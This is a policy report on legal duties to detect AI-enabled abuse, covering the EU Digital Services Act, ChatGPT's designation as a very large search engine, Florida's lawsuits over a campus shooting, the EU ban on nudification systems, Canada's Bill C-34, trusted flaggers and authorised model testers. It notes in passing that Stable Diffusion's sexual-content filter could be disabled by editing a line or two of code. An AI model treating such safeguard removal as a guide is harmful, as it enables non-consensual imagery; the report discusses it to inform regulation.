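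That distinction doesn't suit AI-enabled abuse well. After the classmate's report, the network can store a digital fingerprint of the image and block further uploads of it, which counts as specific monitoring under the Court's reasoning. But an image model makes a new picture every time, so if the student uses the app to generate a second nude, the fingerprint won't match. The network would then need software or a reviewer to decide whether an unfamiliar image shows a real person who never agreed to it, which is an independent judgement about new content. A legal duty to catch new deepfakes is therefore much easier to challenge under Article 8 than a duty to catch copies, which is fairly safe.

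Critics doubt that the distinction holds even for copies. Gosztonyi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Angelopoulos, who argued that copyright filters must examine every item in a collection to recognise an unwanted one. They also conclude that when the European Parliament objected to part of the EU's draft law on terrorist content, it mostly changed the vocabulary. The Commission had proposed that companies use "proactive measures", which Parliament said would breach the monitoring ban. The final text refers to "specific measures", which can still include filters.

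In December 2025 the Court of Justice avoided the problem by deciding a case under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Someone had posted a woman's photos and phone number on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site run by Russmedia, in an ad that appeared to offer sexual services. Publi24 removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already appeared on other sites. The Court ruled that Publi24 was partly responsible for the personal data in its users' ads, and that the protection for hosts did not apply. Publi24 should have identified ads containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, checked who the advertisers were, and taken steps to prevent copying.

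This is close to a duty to detect, and the facts are similar to the classmate's. A sexual deepfake of a real person could well count as sensitive personal data, so platforms in the EU may already have to look for such images before anyone reports them. The case also shows how little notice and action can achieve when copies spread within an hour.

The Court said the obligation "cannot… be classified" as general monitoring. Keller finds this odd, since Publi24 would probably have to review every ad and judge its legality. A 2025 critique on Verfassungsblog likewise accuses the Court of demanding comprehensive monitoring of public communication online. In a follow-up for Tech Policy Press, *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Keller adds that a platform must go through a great deal of other material to find the worst, and may then learn of frauds or libels for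 which it loses its exemption. Article 7 covers searches that the law requires, but she doubts it removes this risk.

Courts have not settled how far the ruling extends. It interpreted the DSA's predecessor, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and courts might limit it to advertising sites or especially harmful content. Keller hopes they will, though she is sceptical of the legal arguments for doing so. She expects the largest platforms to cope by adapting their existing filters, but smaller rivals may not be able to.

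The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar core. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that platforms must assess the risks that their services and algorithms create, and then reduce them. For adults, the Act deals mainly with illegal content, but on services that children are likely to use, it also covers some lawful content that could harm them. It has no counterpart to Article 8 of the DSA. The regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages, so British law can require detection openly, which the DSA can do only indirectly.

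### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* reports that this figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, over the six months to March 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) adds that the Commission publishes such figures as companies report them, without endorsing how they counted. The only other search engines in this tier are Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

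ChatGPT was legally difficult to classify as a search engine because it writes answers, while search engines traditionally list links. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that takes queries on any subject, can in principle search the whole web, and "returns results in any format". Schaal and colleagues had argued in February that "any format" includes a written answer. The Commission reached the same result in two sentences of its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It said that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, takes this to mean that a service's functions matter more than its label, and expects the makers of other assistants with web search to study the decision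 closely.

The meaning of "hybrid" for the rest of ChatGPT is less clear. Many conversations involve no web search, and a person can use ChatGPT to write scam messages or discuss an attack without one. If the designation covers only search, it excludes most of the misuse relevant to this report.

Earlier designations partly support the narrow reading. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. The Commission likewise designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of its public Channels feature. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, chose careful wording, saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA".

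The broad reading starts from Article 34, which covers risks from a service "and its related systems" and from how people use the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a related system, and the Commission claims the power to investigate "any related system". The broad reading fits the text better because the same product generates both search answers and ordinary chat answers, but no court has ruled on it.

 

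The European Commission says the new duties begin in January 2027, four months after OpenAI received notice of the decision. OpenAI will then have to assess how people misuse the service, reduce the risks it finds and submit to audits. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the assessments to be harder for an AI company than for a traditional platform, because models and features change often and there is little guidance.

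### What a search engine escapes

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to ChatGPT, but some of the basic ones may not. The DSA assigns each duty to a type of service, and several of the duties that matter most for detecting abuse apply to hosts or platforms, not to search engines.

| Rule | Services it covers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6: conditional exemption | Hosts | Only if it is a host, and probably not for what the model itself writes |
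| Article 7: voluntary searches | All intermediaries | Yes |
| Article 8: no general monitoring duty | All intermediaries | Yes |
| Article 16: notice and action | Hosts | Only if it is a host |
| Article 18: reporting threats to life or safety | Hosts | Only if it is a host |
| Article 22: priority for trusted flaggers | Online platforms | No |
| Articles 34 and 35: risk assessment and mitigation | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from January 2027 |
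| Article 37: independent audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from January 2027 |

It is unclear whether ChatGPT is a host. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service and recognises only three kinds: services that transmit information, services that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosts, which store information at users' request. The recitals call for a case-by-case assessment of which kind a particular search engine is. Schaal and colleagues argue in Verfassungsblog that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback to personalise its answers. It also keeps users' past conversations, which looks even more like hosting. The Commission did not settle the point in its announcement.

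Whether ChatGPT is a host matters most for Article 18. If it is, the DSA requires OpenAI to tell the authorities when it becomes aware of a conversation in which a user seems to be planning a murder. Otherwise, the DSA lets OpenAI decide whether to tell them.

On either view, OpenAI does not have to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices about ChatGPT. Article 22 binds online platforms, which show users' content to the public at the users' request, and an answer in a private chat does not fit that description. OpenAI could still agree to work with trusted flaggers, since Article 35 lists such cooperation among the measures a very large search engine may take to reduce its risks.

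## The case for model developers: safeguards, product liability and chatbot duties

The main reason for giving the duty to model developers is that they can act before platforms can. A social network can act only once the student has posted the nude image. The company that runs the model receives the photo and the instruction some minutes earlier, and if it refuses them, there is no image to report, remove or copy.

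Developers also shape a model's behavior by choosing its training data, training it to refuse certain requests and putting filters around it. One change can reach every app that sends requests to that model. A regulator that started with the apps would have to deal with each app's maker separately.

Some abuse never reaches a platform. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that in the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. OpenAI was probably the only other party that could have seen those questions in time.

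Refusals are most effective against people who need one of the most capable models, because only a few companies offer them. Someone who wants a nude image can switch to an open-weight model, so a refusal is much less effective there.

A developer can reply that a request rarely shows what the user will do with the answer. A new student or a caterer might ask when the campus is busiest. A message asking a relative for emergency money is fraud only if the sender is lying. Ikner's questions look alarming together and in hindsight, but a company trying to detect similar users has to decide how many criminology students and crime novelists it is willing to flag by mistake.

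Downloaded models are a harder problem because their developers have no record of use in which to detect abuse. Developers can still build in safeguards before release, but users can often remove them. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, came with a filter against sexual images that a user could switch off by editing a line or two of code.

The law can reach developers through product liability, a ban on certain AI systems, or specific duties for chatbots, and each would require something different of them.

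### Product liability

In American law, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries the defect causes. A product has a design defect if the flaw is in the plan and therefore in every copy. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost, which is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in a 2015 asbestos case. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it should have foreseen and users would not know about.

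Under these rules, a developer would test its model for dangerous behaviour, fix what it reasonably could and tell users about the rest. It would not ordinarily have to monitor its customers, just as a carmaker has to fit good brakes but doesn't have to monitor how people drive. Warnings also do little against deliberate abuse, because they reach the abuser rather than the future victims who need them. American courts have sometimes required psychotherapists to protect someone a patient has threatened, but that duty comes from negligence law and the special relationship between therapist and patient.

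Courts could still come to treat monitoring as part of a chatbot's design. Unlike a car, a chatbot keeps running on its maker's computers after release, so a plaintiff could argue that a safer alternative design would have included software that recognises when a user is planning violence and stops the conversation. If a court agreed, a developer would have to look for abuse, or its product would be defective. However, plaintiffs could use the developer's own records of misuse against it, as with the employers Kraakman described.

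Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is testing some of these ideas in a lawsuit he filed in state court in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The negligence count in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists failures to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks, but not a failure to monitor users or alert the police. Uthmeier has made that criticism elsewhere, telling reporters that Ikner's questions should at the very least have raised a red flag to law enforcement.

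In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and restrict the chatbot's human-like manner (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). These demands mostly concern design and access, although OpenAI could hardly exclude minors without checking everyone's age. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

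Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI wants a federal court in Florida to dismiss three separate suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The company has also relied on the First Amendment, a defence that one victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

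Precedent supports both sides. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to let two mushroom pickers sue the publisher of a guide that had led them to eat poisonous mushrooms, because product liability covers objects and not the ideas in a book. In Garcia, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas its chatbots expressed. A correct answer about campus hours resembles the mushroom guide, and is harder to attack than the guide because it is true, while a missing safeguard resembles the design claims in Garcia. The plaintiffs' chances therefore depend a good deal on whether they sue over what ChatGPT told Ikner or over the safeguards OpenAI left out. The EU has avoided part of this dispute by counting software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

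Even a successful product liability theory would cover only some AI-enabled abuse. American product liability law mainly compensates people for bodily injury and property damage, so it fits the shooting better than the two most common forms of abuse. The classmate suffered humiliation and the scam victim lost money, and courts usually leave such losses to other areas of law.

The classmate would face another obstacle in holding the model's developer liable, because the developer supplied only one part of the app the student used. A component's maker is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. The developer could argue that its general image model was not defective and that the app maker should have added a filter.

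Liability also works only on companies that have money. Character.AI, the defendant in Garcia, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney is bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hiring much of its staff. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects the technology to survive the bankruptcy. It wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies and require them to test for child safety and publish the results.

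### The EU's ban on nudification systems

European law now keeps certain AI systems off the market, so regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One covers systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban direct fallout from the Grok scandal. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

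A provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. This ban should cover any site that advertises that it can make nudes of strangers.

For other systems, the test has two parts. First, the forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A system is illegal only if it meets both parts. (Some summaries, including Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), give the standard as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is the wording of Article 35 of the DSA.)

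Suppose the classmate's app is a general photo editor. After Grok, its maker can hardly claim that the request was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" presumably means that a tester would get similar results by repeating the request, so a one-off image would not be enough. The student modified nothing, so the case depends on the safeguards. A filter that blocked "remove her clothes" but allowed an obvious rewording would probably be inadequate, since providers must take foreseeable misuse into account.

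It is less clear whether the provider must also monitor its users. Article 5 does not explicitly say so, and a provider could try to comply with a filter that checks every photo and result, blocks nudes and keeps no record of who asked. The company would then not know if one user had tried forty times.

The duty to correct "observed or reported misuse" seems to require more, but a company that doesn't look for misuse will observe little of it. It can't rely on reports either, because a victim who finds a nude image online often doesn't know which app made it.

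Recital 12 of the European Union law lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filters, abuse detection, and notice and action. It adds that a provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it through a website, "could" also follow up and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. The word "could" makes monitoring optional, but the same recital treats safeguards as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If the leading companies use abuse detection, a rival without it will find it hard to argue that its own safeguards are adequate. Article 5 probably doesn't require providers to monitor users today, but it could come to require this without new legislation as industry practice changes. Article 8 of the DSA might not prevent this, since it protects only intermediary services, and the maker of a standalone image app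 may not provide one.

The ban also misses several of the parties that it might seem to cover:

- **The model's developer.** Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as something different from a system built on it. The app maker is the provider in the classmate's case. A company that only supplies the underlying model may escape, much as it may under Minnesota's law, unless it also offers the model through an app or website of its own.
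- **The student.** The Act restricts use only by a "deployer", which in this law means someone who uses the system in a professional capacity. A student who undresses a classmate for private reasons is a matter for criminal law.
- **Partly clothed images.** The ban covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity. An AI image of a stranger in a bikini is legal under Article 5, however degrading, and many of the requests to Grok were for bikinis.

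For open-weight releases, Recital 12 calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the company distributed the system. Lawyers will also have to work out whether deleting a filter counts as "significant technical modification". If deleting it by editing one line of code does not count, a company that releases a complete image system with such a filter could be breaking the law from the day of release.

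### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government has proposed separate duties for social media and chatbots in one statute. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise large services and smaller ones that the government designates as risky. Its seven kinds of harmful content include intimate images shared without consent (realistic AI fakes count), child sexual abuse material and content that incites violence, but not fraud.

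| | Social media (sections 32 to 47) | Chatbots (sections 48 to 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reduce the risk that users see harmful content | Reduce the risk that the chatbot gives users harmful content |
| Limits on that duty | The Commission must consider the service's size and means; no disproportionate limits on expression | None in the corresponding section |
| User reports | Confirm receipt and tell both sides what the company did | Confirm receipt |
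| Intimate images and child abuse material | Block within 24 hours of finding them or receiving a valid report | No equivalent |
| AI-made content | Label realistic fakes where reasonable | No equivalent |
| Evidence | Keep removed violent or terrorist content for a year | No equivalent |
| A user who expresses an intention to kill | No equivalent | Interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services |
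| The chatbot's own conduct | No equivalent | Reduce the risk of posing as a human, manipulating users or encouraging violence |
| Police | Disclose any criteria for telling them | Disclose any criteria for telling them |

The social media rules mostly cover content that one user shows to others. The chatbot rules mainly protect the user, so they do less to address a user who wants to harm somebody else. They also apply only to conversational systems that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. ChatGPT probably qualifies, but the classmate's photo-editing app does not.

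Under Section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search its service proactively for harmful content, except that regulations may make services block uploads of child sexual abuse material. But if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, Section 51 requires the chatbot to stop immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and offers contact with a human being. To comply, the company needs software that checks what every user types, so Section 51 is in practice a duty to detect. The two sections are formally consistent, because a statement of intention is not necessarily "harmful content" as the bill defines it.

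The duty is also narrow. Ikner's reported questions would not clearly have triggered it, since he asked about school shootings but, in the published excerpts, didn't say he planned one. A factual answer about campus hours would hardly count as incitement either. And once the chatbot has displayed a crisis line, Section 51 doesn't require anyone at the company to read the conversation. Talking to a counsellor may well help a person in despair, but it doesn't alert the intended victim.

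The Canadian bill leaves reporting to the police optional. Section 58 requires a chatbot company to publish a safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding when to tell the police about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A company with no criteria could truthfully say it has none. The company must also tell the Commission how many reports it made and to which agencies. Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but guidelines are weaker than an obligation. The DSA is stricter, at least for hosts. The gap is surprising because the bill came four months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting without telling the police.

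Section 11 exempts private messages on social media from the duties in the Act but has no similar exemption for chatbots. A company would therefore have to detect a threat that a user types to a chatbot, but not the same threat sent privately to a friend. The difference is defensible because a chatbot company has to process the words anyway to produce a reply and no second person's privacy is at stake, although many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend.

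### Criminal penalties and frontier AI laws

Uthmeier wants to go much further than Canada, and in September 2026 he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product could be liable, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A court could fine the company, make it pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its business in Florida. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that the proposal would also cover scammers' use of AI.

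Taken literally, Uthmeier's proposal could apply to almost everyone in the AI stack, perhaps even an app store. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not release the full text, so it is unclear what companies would have to do. A penalty that applied only if a company knew about the abuse would again discourage companies from looking for it, while a penalty that applied regardless of fault could lead them to monitor heavily or leave the state.

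In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Florida's attorney general says that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". But a person who told a stranger when a campus was busy would not normally be guilty of a crime without knowing what the stranger intended. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI had comparable knowledge, or the legislature would have to remove that requirement.

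Florida's legislature next meets in March 2027, and the proposal may not get far. A broader AI bill passed the state Senate earlier in 2026 but stalled in the House, where the speaker wanted federal lawmakers to take the lead, according to CBS News.

Congress has passed no general statute on the most capable, or "frontier", models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children.

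Some states regulate frontier developers, but mainly to prevent catastrophes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. The California law covers some misuse, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Florida State University shooting was far below that threshold. A developer could comply with the California law without checking whether its users were planning a shooting, writing scam messages or making fake nude images of their classmates.

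## The case for accredited third parties: trusted flaggers and auditors

Platforms and model developers take a legal risk when they look for abuse, because plaintiffs and regulators can use what they find against them. They may also earn money from the accounts they would have to close. An outside body has neither problem. If a hotline for image abuse finds the classmate's picture on the social network, it doesn't become liable for the picture or lose a customer.

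The hotline's staff may also have more information than the platform. They can ask the classmate about consent and compare the fake with the original photo, and they will probably write a better report than a student who has never written one. An organisation that specialises in one kind of abuse also sees it on many services, so its staff may recognise a scam on one network from an earlier case on another.

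Hotlines for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are the best example. In the usual process, described in Appelman and Leerssen's *On “Trusted” Flaggers* (2022), an analyst assesses a reported image and, if it is CSAM, alerts the police and the platform. The hotline also adds a digital fingerprint of the image to a shared database, so that other companies can block copies without their moderators having to view it. Some hotlines also search for the material themselves. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) notes that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, is one of the few organisations licensed to do so. Appelman and Leerssen think the system works well partly because CSAM is illegal whatever the context, which is not true of most other content.

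### From YouTube's programme to Article 22

The German news site heise online credits YouTube with the idea of the trusted flagger. YouTube prioritized reports from selected individuals, charities and government agencies, and gave them a tool for reporting many videos at once and feedback on the results. They reported videos under YouTube's own rules, not national law. Appelman and Leerssen found that every flagger had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that there was no public information on who the flaggers were or how often YouTube agreed with them.

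Governments soon wanted similar access. A British police unit began referring terrorist content to platforms in 2010, and in 2016 the European Commission persuaded Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube to sign a hate speech code that committed them to working with trusted flaggers. The companies still decided who qualified as a trusted flagger. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) quotes a 2018 Commission recommendation that defined one as someone "considered by a hosting service provider to have particular expertise".

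Article 22 of the DSA gave that choice to regulators. It did not change the voluntary schemes, many of which still exist. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the Commission counted 47 such schemes, 31 of them run by platforms.

### How accreditation works

An organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the EU country where it is based. It must show expertise in finding and reporting a particular kind of illegal content, independence from online platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Individuals can't apply. Once one regulator has accredited an organisation, every platform within the scope of Article 22 has to recognise it. According to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*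 (Jahangir, 2026), there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by 6 November 2026. They include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers and private anti-piracy firms.

Applying for accreditation can take a lot of work. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) draws on interviews with representatives of seven trusted flaggers, one of whom said that accreditation took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time.

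A trusted flagger must be independent of platforms, but it can have a financial interest in removing the content, as an anti-piracy firm does when film studios pay it. The rule about platforms is itself a little uncertain. One interviewee had to show that the organisation received no platform money, or only a negligible amount, but Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act* reports that some people expect such funding not to count automatically as dependence.

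Suppose the classmate lives in Finland and contacts Someturva, a trusted flagger that deals with online harassment, including intimate images shared without consent. Someturva sends its notice through the same Article 16 mechanism that anyone can use, but the social network must process it ahead of ordinary reports and decide "without undue delay", though Article 22 sets no deadline in hours. The priority applies only within the flagger's designated area, so the network could put the same notice from a trusted flagger for copyright in the ordinary queue.

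A platform must assess a trusted flagger's notice but can reject it, and the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* page states that platforms have "sole responsibility" for the decision. The same page calls trusted flaggers "responsible for detecting potentially illegal content", which is misleading if it suggests a legal duty. Article 22 gives their notices priority but does not require them to look for illegal content. Someturva could spend a year answering victims' messages, never search for an image, and still comply.

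Every trusted flagger must publish a report at least once a year listing how many notices it sent, to which companies, about what kinds of content, and what the companies did in response. If a flagger sends many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, a platform can take the evidence to the regulator that accredited it. The regulator can then suspend the flagger's status while it investigates, and eventually revoke it.

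Only online platforms must give trusted flaggers priority, and small platforms are exempt. Someturva would get no priority from the cloud provider hosting a nudification site, from a search engine, or from the app that made the classmate's image. It could still send the cloud provider an ordinary notice.

A duty to search would also need funding, which Article 22 doesn't provide. One interviewee described flagging as an addition to the organisation's normal work, with no budget of its own. Flaggers would be less independent if platforms paid them directly, so it would be better for regulators to collect a levy from platforms and distribute it to flaggers. The Commission already charges the largest services an annual fee for its own supervision, so the mechanism would not be entirely new.

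### Objections to trusted flagging

Appelman and Leerssen reviewed the evidence and concluded that trusted flagging worked mainly for the police and copyright owners, who have the resources to monitor platforms on a large scale and the influence to make companies respond. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred 26,262 items to platforms in 2019. Appelman and Leerssen describe a paradox: "the more a party is trusted, the less it needs to flag". Some platforms even let copyright owners remove material directly and checked the decision afterwards, if at all.

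They also cite the legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer, who argues that a flagger has a mandate to get content removed and no obligation to protect lawful speech. It will therefore tend to err by flagging lawful speech. They also suggest that these partnerships may be largely for show, making a platform look inclusive without giving outsiders much control. One flagger whom Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed complained that the system felt like a way for very profitable companies to pass on responsibility for illegal content.

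Article 22 partly addresses this. The public can now see who the accredited flaggers are and read their reports, which was impossible under YouTube's non-disclosure agreements. Some of the new flaggers are victim support groups and children's helplines that could not have demanded special treatment from a large platform. But the DSA does nothing about the secrecy of the voluntary schemes, so companies and police units can still keep their private arrangements.

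Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, examines the worry that platforms will "rubberstamp" notices from a trusted source. The evidence is mixed. Under an earlier German law on illegal posts, platforms removed 18% of what specialist complaint bodies reported and 14% of what individuals reported, a small gap that the specialists' expertise could explain. In a study of copyright notices, the effect was much larger, and platforms often removed material without significant review. However, Facebook refused to remove election disinformation that the Dutch interior ministry flagged, although this evidence covers only five requests.

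Rubber-stamping therefore seems to depend on the subject. A platform is likely to trust a flagger when the legal question looks simple or a refusal could be expensive, and to check more carefully when the content is political. A sexual deepfake looks simple, so wrongful removals are possible if the flagger is mistaken about consent. The person who posted it can appeal, but the platform does not have to tell them that a trusted flagger reported the post, or whether the flagger found it with automated tools. This would be easy to fix by adding a line to the explanation platforms already have to send.

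State bodies raise a more serious problem, because a platform may find it hard to refuse an agency that can also penalise it, and the agency may get lawful speech removed without going to court. In a case about police requests to remove Palestinian posts, Israel's Supreme Court held that such requests are acts of the state and need a legal basis, but found no direct violation of free expression unless they stopped the platform from making its own decision. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), about American officials who pressed platforms over Covid-19 misinformation, the US Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had no standing.

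The DSA reduces the risk by giving priority only to notices about illegal content, so a police unit can't use Article 22 to enforce a platform's rules against merely offensive posts. But Van de Kerkhof finds loopholes. Amazon, Facebook and Instagram have said they will add the new flaggers to their existing systems, and such systems usually also accept reports under the company's own rules. A Hungarian flagger could also use Hungary's restrictions on LGBT content in advertising to report a post that is legal everywhere else in the EU, although a careful platform would block it only in Hungary.

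The dispute has sharpened since October 2026, when the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts about migrant smuggling and related subjects and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals. Jahangir points out that this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own draft guidelines from May, which recommend that an authority with the power to issue removal orders not also be a trusted flagger. A coalition of 28 rights groups has asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 had already argued in July that law enforcement should generally not have trusted flagger status.

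But excluding every public body would be a mistake. Financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal are trusted flaggers for scams, and a supervisor can quickly check whether the firm in an AI-made investment advert has a licence. The draft guidelines would let a department of a public authority qualify if it is sufficiently autonomous and has no power to order removals, which seems a sensible compromise. This compromise would protect users better in fraud cases than in migration disputes, where much of what an agency wants removed may be political speech.

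### Accreditation for AI models

Trusted flaggers can report a post because they can see it, but they can't see the student's instruction to the photo-editing app or Ikner's questions to ChatGPT.

Trusted flaggers could still report some models. A site where programmers share open-weight models stores what its users upload and shows it to the public, so it is probably an online platform under the DSA unless it is too small. If national law prohibited a model variant built to undress a particular person, a trusted flagger could send the site a priority notice about it. An outside body, the Internet Watch Foundation, has already found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, according to a British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

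For private use of a model, outsiders need either permission to test it or access to the company's records.

| Role | Who grants access or permission | What the outsider examines | Can it detect live misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised tester (UK) | The Secretary of State | The model's answers to the tester's own requests | No |
| External auditor | The company, under a law or an agreement | The company's controls, and perhaps samples of its records | Only what appears in the records it receives |
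| Vetted researcher (EU) | A national regulator | Data from a very large platform or search engine | Mostly patterns in past use |

**Authorised testers.** Testers can check whether an image model will produce CSAM by asking it to, but in Britain a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for testers it authorises. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the bill, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could not otherwise identify when their safeguards failed. The bill already included a narrower power to permit CSAM testing. The amendments extended it to advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, so testers could also check whether a model would undress an adult like the classmate.

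The measure is now in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The Act lets the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations and decide who may use it. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide from July, notes that only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. Testers face the same legal risk as before until the testing power is in force and the Secretary of State has made the regulations and authorised someone to test.

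The government expects both technology companies and child protection charities to do the testing. A developer could therefore be authorised to test its own model, which the independence requirement for trusted flaggers would rule out. The defence also permits testing without requiring it.

Unlike a developer's monitoring, outside testing works on open-weight models. A charity can download the model and test it without the developer's help. If the charity repeatedly gets forbidden images, that is also useful evidence for enforcing the EU's ban on nudification systems, which depends partly on whether the output is "reproducible". But the test can't show who else is making such images. It could show that the app would undress the classmate, but not that a student had already used it to do so.

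External auditors check whether a company's own controls work, as in the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). They could also detect abuse themselves if the company gave them a sample of conversations to label and compare with what its software had flagged. But serious abuse is rare. If one conversation in 20,000 involved planning an attack (an invented figure), a random sample of 100,000 would contain about five. Even if the software had caught four of the five, the auditor would know very little about its true success rate. Searching for suspicious conversations would find more cases, but the auditor would miss any that didn't match the search terms.

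Auditors are also less independent than trusted flaggers, since the company they assess usually pays them. Accountants have the same problem, and the law deals with it partly by making them liable for careless work. An auditor can refuse to approve the company's controls but can't block a user.

Under Article 40 of the DSA, a national regulator can require a very large platform or search engine to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests, a stricter test than trusted flaggers face. They must also protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

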